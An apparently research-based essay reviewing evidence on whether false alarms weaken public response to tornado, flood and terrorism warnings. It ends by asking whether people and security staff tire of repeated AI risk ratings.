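Twenty warnings in a row without harm are therefore only weak evidence that a forecaster exaggerates. People also have good reason to keep responding if taking the precaution is less than a twentieth as bad as the harm it would prevent. Sheltering in a bathroom for twenty minutes usually meets that condition, but spending a week away from home and work may not.

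### Tornado warnings

The most worrying evidence comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared casualties from more than 20,000 American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase in that share of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much areas differ, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

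Simmons and Sutter allowed for differences such as each tornado's strength and how early the warning came, but they had no record of who took shelter. Areas with many false alarms might also be more dangerous for other reasons. For instance, poor radar coverage may lead forecasters to issue more false alarms and to describe real tornadoes less precisely.

Lost trust could explain the link. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues found that people who thought their warnings were often wrong trusted the National Weather Service less. Those with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. The data came from a September 2012 online survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes damaged trust, so forecasters can't protect it just by warning less often.

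Within a month of the event, Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had actually done. People were less likely to act in counties with a higher false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false alarms. They estimated that if half of residents took some protective action in one county, about 45 percent would do so in a similar county with a ratio ten percentage points higher. Yet almost two-thirds of residents rated false alarms as rare, at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although the ratio was above 50 percent in most areas.

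By contrast, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that neither the number of local tornado warnings nor the share that were false alarms predicted whether people had acted on a warning. They compared five years of warning records with four online surveys, which had 4,162 participants across the southeastern United States. Participants guessed on average that 39 percent of their local warnings were false alarms, while the true average was about 87 percent, and their guesses did not correlate with the local records.

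Chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Trainor and colleagues found that a ten-point rise in the false alarm rate cut the odds of acting by 18 percent, while the uncertainty ranges in Lim and colleagues' results allow a cut of at most about 6 percent. The studies also differ in ways that might matter. Lim and colleagues covered one region and asked people to recall past warnings, which is less reliable than asking within a month. Their survey took place in 2016, after emergency alerts had reached mobile phones.

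Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken protective action. People who take shelter at every warning may remember more false alarms because they have sheltered unnecessarily more often. If so, the belief is a result of responding to warnings, not a cause. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, with no significant increase in anger. About 58 percent said they would be more likely to follow the next warning, and 38 percent said they would second-guess it.

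### Floods and an online experiment

Newer studies of floods in Japan disagree in much the same way. In *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025) examined 127 municipalities that received flood warnings during heavy rain in 2018 and found more deaths and injuries where the false alarm ratio was higher. But they had false alarm ratios only for four whole prefectures, so any other difference among the four could explain the result.

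In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu. People who believed that false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, though the effect was weaker among those who felt positive about false alarms. As in the American studies, the perceived false alarm ratio was unrelated to the actual one. But *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, based on a survey of 419 people in Chiba, near Tokyo, found no significant effect of such beliefs on any protective action.

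An experiment can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning who hears false alarms. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), 2,000 British residents played a ten-season game for real money. Each season, players had 500 points, saw the forecast chance of extreme weather, and said how much they would pay for protection. The forecast included a warning if the stated chance was 60 percent or more. For the first nine seasons, one group got accurate forecasts, and the other two got forecasts that were wrong in different directions.

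| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Seasons with a false alarm | Seasons with a missed event | Average offer in season 10 after a warning | Average offer in season 10 after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 14% | 14% | 330 points | 170 points |
| Prone to false alarms | 47% | 14% | 305 points | 170 points |
| Prone to missed events | 14% | 47% | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms reduced the average offer after a warning by 8 percent, a small effect by statistical convention (0.2 standard deviations). The probability stated in the forecast affected offers more. But the effect of false alarms lasted, since those in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as those in the last three.

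The players were arguably too forgiving. In the group prone to false alarms, extreme weather followed only about 43 percent of warnings, compared with about 72 percent in the accurate group. A player who had worked this out would have had reason to offer about 40 percent less. But players had only nine seasons to learn this, and a few points in a ten-minute game matter much less than a night in an evacuation centre.

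On this evidence, a modest cry-wolf effect seems likely, but people seem unlikely to largely stop responding to warnings, at least when the precaution is easy to take. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are undecided about a tornado to issue the warning. However, the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings of hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective at prompting early action over time.

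### The American terrorism colours

The US government introduced its colour-coded terrorism alert, the Homeland Security Advisory System, in March 2002. The levels ran from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). The alert level started at yellow and never went lower.

| Dates | Level | Where it applied | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–24 September 2002 | Orange | Whole country | First anniversary of the 2001 attacks |
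| 7–27 February 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Intelligence about al-Qaeda |
| 17 March–16 April 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Invasion of Iraq |
| 20–30 May 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
| 21 December 2003–9 January 2004 | Orange | Whole country | Intelligence about holiday attacks |
| 1 August–10 November 2004 | Orange | Financial districts in and around New York and Washington | Evidence that al-Qaeda had studied the buildings |
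| 7 July–12 August 2005 | Orange | Public transport | London bombings |
| From 10 August 2006 | Red for flights from Britain, for three days; orange for other flights | Aviation | Plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives |

The whole country was at orange for about 93 days, or 3 percent of the system's nine years, and the national level didn't change after January 2004. The colours therefore can't have lost credibility simply because officials raised the level too often.

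A bigger problem was that people learned so little from a change of colour. Officials rarely named a place or a date, and afterwards people couldn't tell whether police had stopped an attack or nobody had planned one. In February 2003, officials suggested that households keep duct tape and plastic sheeting in case of a chemical attack. Shops sold out, and comedians mocked the advice for months. Cities also had to pay for extra policing, which the US Conference of Mayors estimated cost about $70 million a week in March 2003.

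Officials also had little reason to lower a level, because anyone who did so shortly before an attack would be blamed, while keeping it in place carried hardly any personal risk. The aviation level stayed at orange for more than four and a half years, so frequent flyers heard the same announcement on every trip.

Some people also suspected political motives. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, wrote in 2009 that cabinet colleagues had urged raising the level just before the 2004 presidential election. Ridge resisted, and the level did not change. The task force that reviewed the colours in 2009 found that the public was at best indifferent to them and at worst had lost confidence in them.

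The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded threat levels in April 2011. It had two alerts, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and about to happen. In each alert, officials were to describe the threat as far as secrecy allowed, tell people what to do, and set an expiry date, which they could extend. The expiry date reversed the old incentive to leave warnings in place, because officials now had to justify extending an alert.

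But the threshold was so high that the department issued no alerts in the first four and a half years. In December 2015 it added bulletins, which describe general trends rather than specific threats. It renewed them so regularly that one was in force for most of the next few years, which was similar to being at yellow again, except that the bulletins included reasons and advice.

### Near misses and low levels

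People can also become complacent after coming through real danger unhurt, even if they have heard no false alarms. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments published in 2008. They described a spacecraft project to participants and varied how the mission ended. The managers made the same decisions in each version, but participants rated a manager whose mission escaped disaster by luck about as highly as one whose mission succeeded, and higher than one whose mission failed. In related experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't.

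In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin showed that the way a near miss is described can change how people respond to it. They used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Participants underestimated the danger and took more risks when they saw the earlier event as a disaster that had not happened, but were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as one that had almost happened.

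*Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a similar pattern after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents who had escaped serious damage tended to assume that aftershocks would be mild too. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* argues that every safe experience competes with the warning that preceded it. Factory workers may take a noise warning seriously on their first day but ignore it after a year without noticing any hearing loss.

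A low level can reassure people too much, as "normal" may have done for climbers on Mount Ontake. Frequent warnings can make this worse. Kotani and colleagues describe an experiment in which Oikawa and Katada compared frequent evacuation advice with advice that avoided false alarms. Frequent advice increased evacuation at first, but the benefit faded, and participants increasingly treated the absence of advice as a reason to stay. A town that issues many warnings may therefore need to remind people that they can be in danger even when it hasn't issued one.

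### Adding a probability, a reason or an instruction

Giving a probability with a weather warning seems to make people more likely to follow it. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington ran an experiment on decisions about winter weather such as icy roads, which PreventionWeb describes as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. The effect was only moderate, according to Lim and colleagues, and lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. But Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people trusted and followed the advice more when it came with a probability.

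*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two further experiments that compared the usual warning, an outline on a map, with five ways of showing probability. People who saw probabilities understood the chance of a tornado better and trusted the warning more. Colour-coding caused several misunderstandings, so plain numbers may be safer.

The evidence for adding a reason is weaker. In a field experiment with real storms, *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* compared standard warnings with ones that also described the likely damage. The extra description did not lead more people to change their behaviour, but issuing the warning closer to the storm did. But describing the likely damage doesn't explain why forecasters are worried. Watanabe and colleagues recommend explaining why a warning went out and why it had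 to come early. They also suggest that Japanese officials stop calling a false alarm *karaburi*, a swing and a miss in baseball, and call it *suburi*, a practice swing. Both ideas fit their survey results, but the survey didn't test either.

The evidence on instructions comes mostly from surveys. In 2012, Michele Wood, Dennis Mileti and colleagues analysed a national sample of American households. Households that had received advice on preparing for disasters, or had seen others prepare, tended to have prepared more themselves. But people who were already preparing may have noticed more advice, so an experiment would be better evidence.

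Agencies can also talk to people after a false alarm. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) argues that experts, officials and communities should build trust before and after events. American tornado forecasters have no routine way to tell the public that a warning was a false alarm, or to explain why. The UCL centre thinks openness can reduce scepticism.

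### Do people tire of AI warnings?

Direct evidence about AI is limited. In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence that warning people about one kind of AI risk doesn't distract them from another, but the experiments weren't designed to test how people respond after years of such headlines.

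Polls show no clear sign of fatigue either. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI was 37 percent in 2021, 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in 2025. Many prominent warnings appeared during those years. But general concern about AI is a poor measure of whether a hospital would install a security update because a developer had rated a new model Critical.

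Repeated top ratings without visible harm may dull people's attention. Astra's more capable successors will probably be rated Critical for cybersecurity too. If each such model had an independent 5 percent chance of contributing to a severe attack in its first year, there would be a 77 percent chance that none of the first five did. A run without a severe attack would therefore be likely even if the ratings were right, and it might also mean that the safeguards had worked. Many people would probably still conclude that the ratings were exaggerated.

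The opposite worry is that developers gain from alarming ratings, because calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful. This suspicion goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse and critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning looks like a false alarm, but withholding the model could still have been a justified precaution, since nobody knew in February how people would use it.

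Both worries could be correct. A frightening rating might bring a company customers and press coverage this year but lead people to take every developer's warnings somewhat less seriously in later years. The company would get most of the benefit and suffer only part of the harm, so it might exaggerate even if that hurt the industry as a whole.

A high rating is more believable if the company gives something up because of it. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and restricted its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, which suggests the rating was more than advertising. But limited access can also make a product seem more desirable, so the restrictions could still be partly marketing. Independent test results are better evidence, because outsiders can check the capability without guessing at the company's motives.

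Most of the people who need to act on an AI rating are regulators, security teams and laboratory suppliers, so studies of households may not predict their behaviour well. They have more expertise than households, but they may also hear many more alarms. For staff who monitor AI systems, experiments with machine alarms are a closer comparison. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a laboratory test in which people watched for road hazards while listening to warning sounds. Participants ignored the sounds once they included false alarms, even when they were fairly reliable. Other driving studies found that people complied about equally often whatever the false alarm rate. If false alarms do lead AI monitoring staff to ignore alerts, a company that requires a response within 30 minutes also needs to track how many alerts staff dismiss and whether they check them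 properly.

Researchers could adapt the British weather game to test whether people tire of AI risk ratings. They could show security staff a series of ratings over several months, most of them followed by no harm, and measure how much effort the staff put into each new precaution. They could also show half of the staff how many attacks the safeguards had blocked. If that half kept up its effort while the other half's effort declined, developers would have a good reason to publish those figures.
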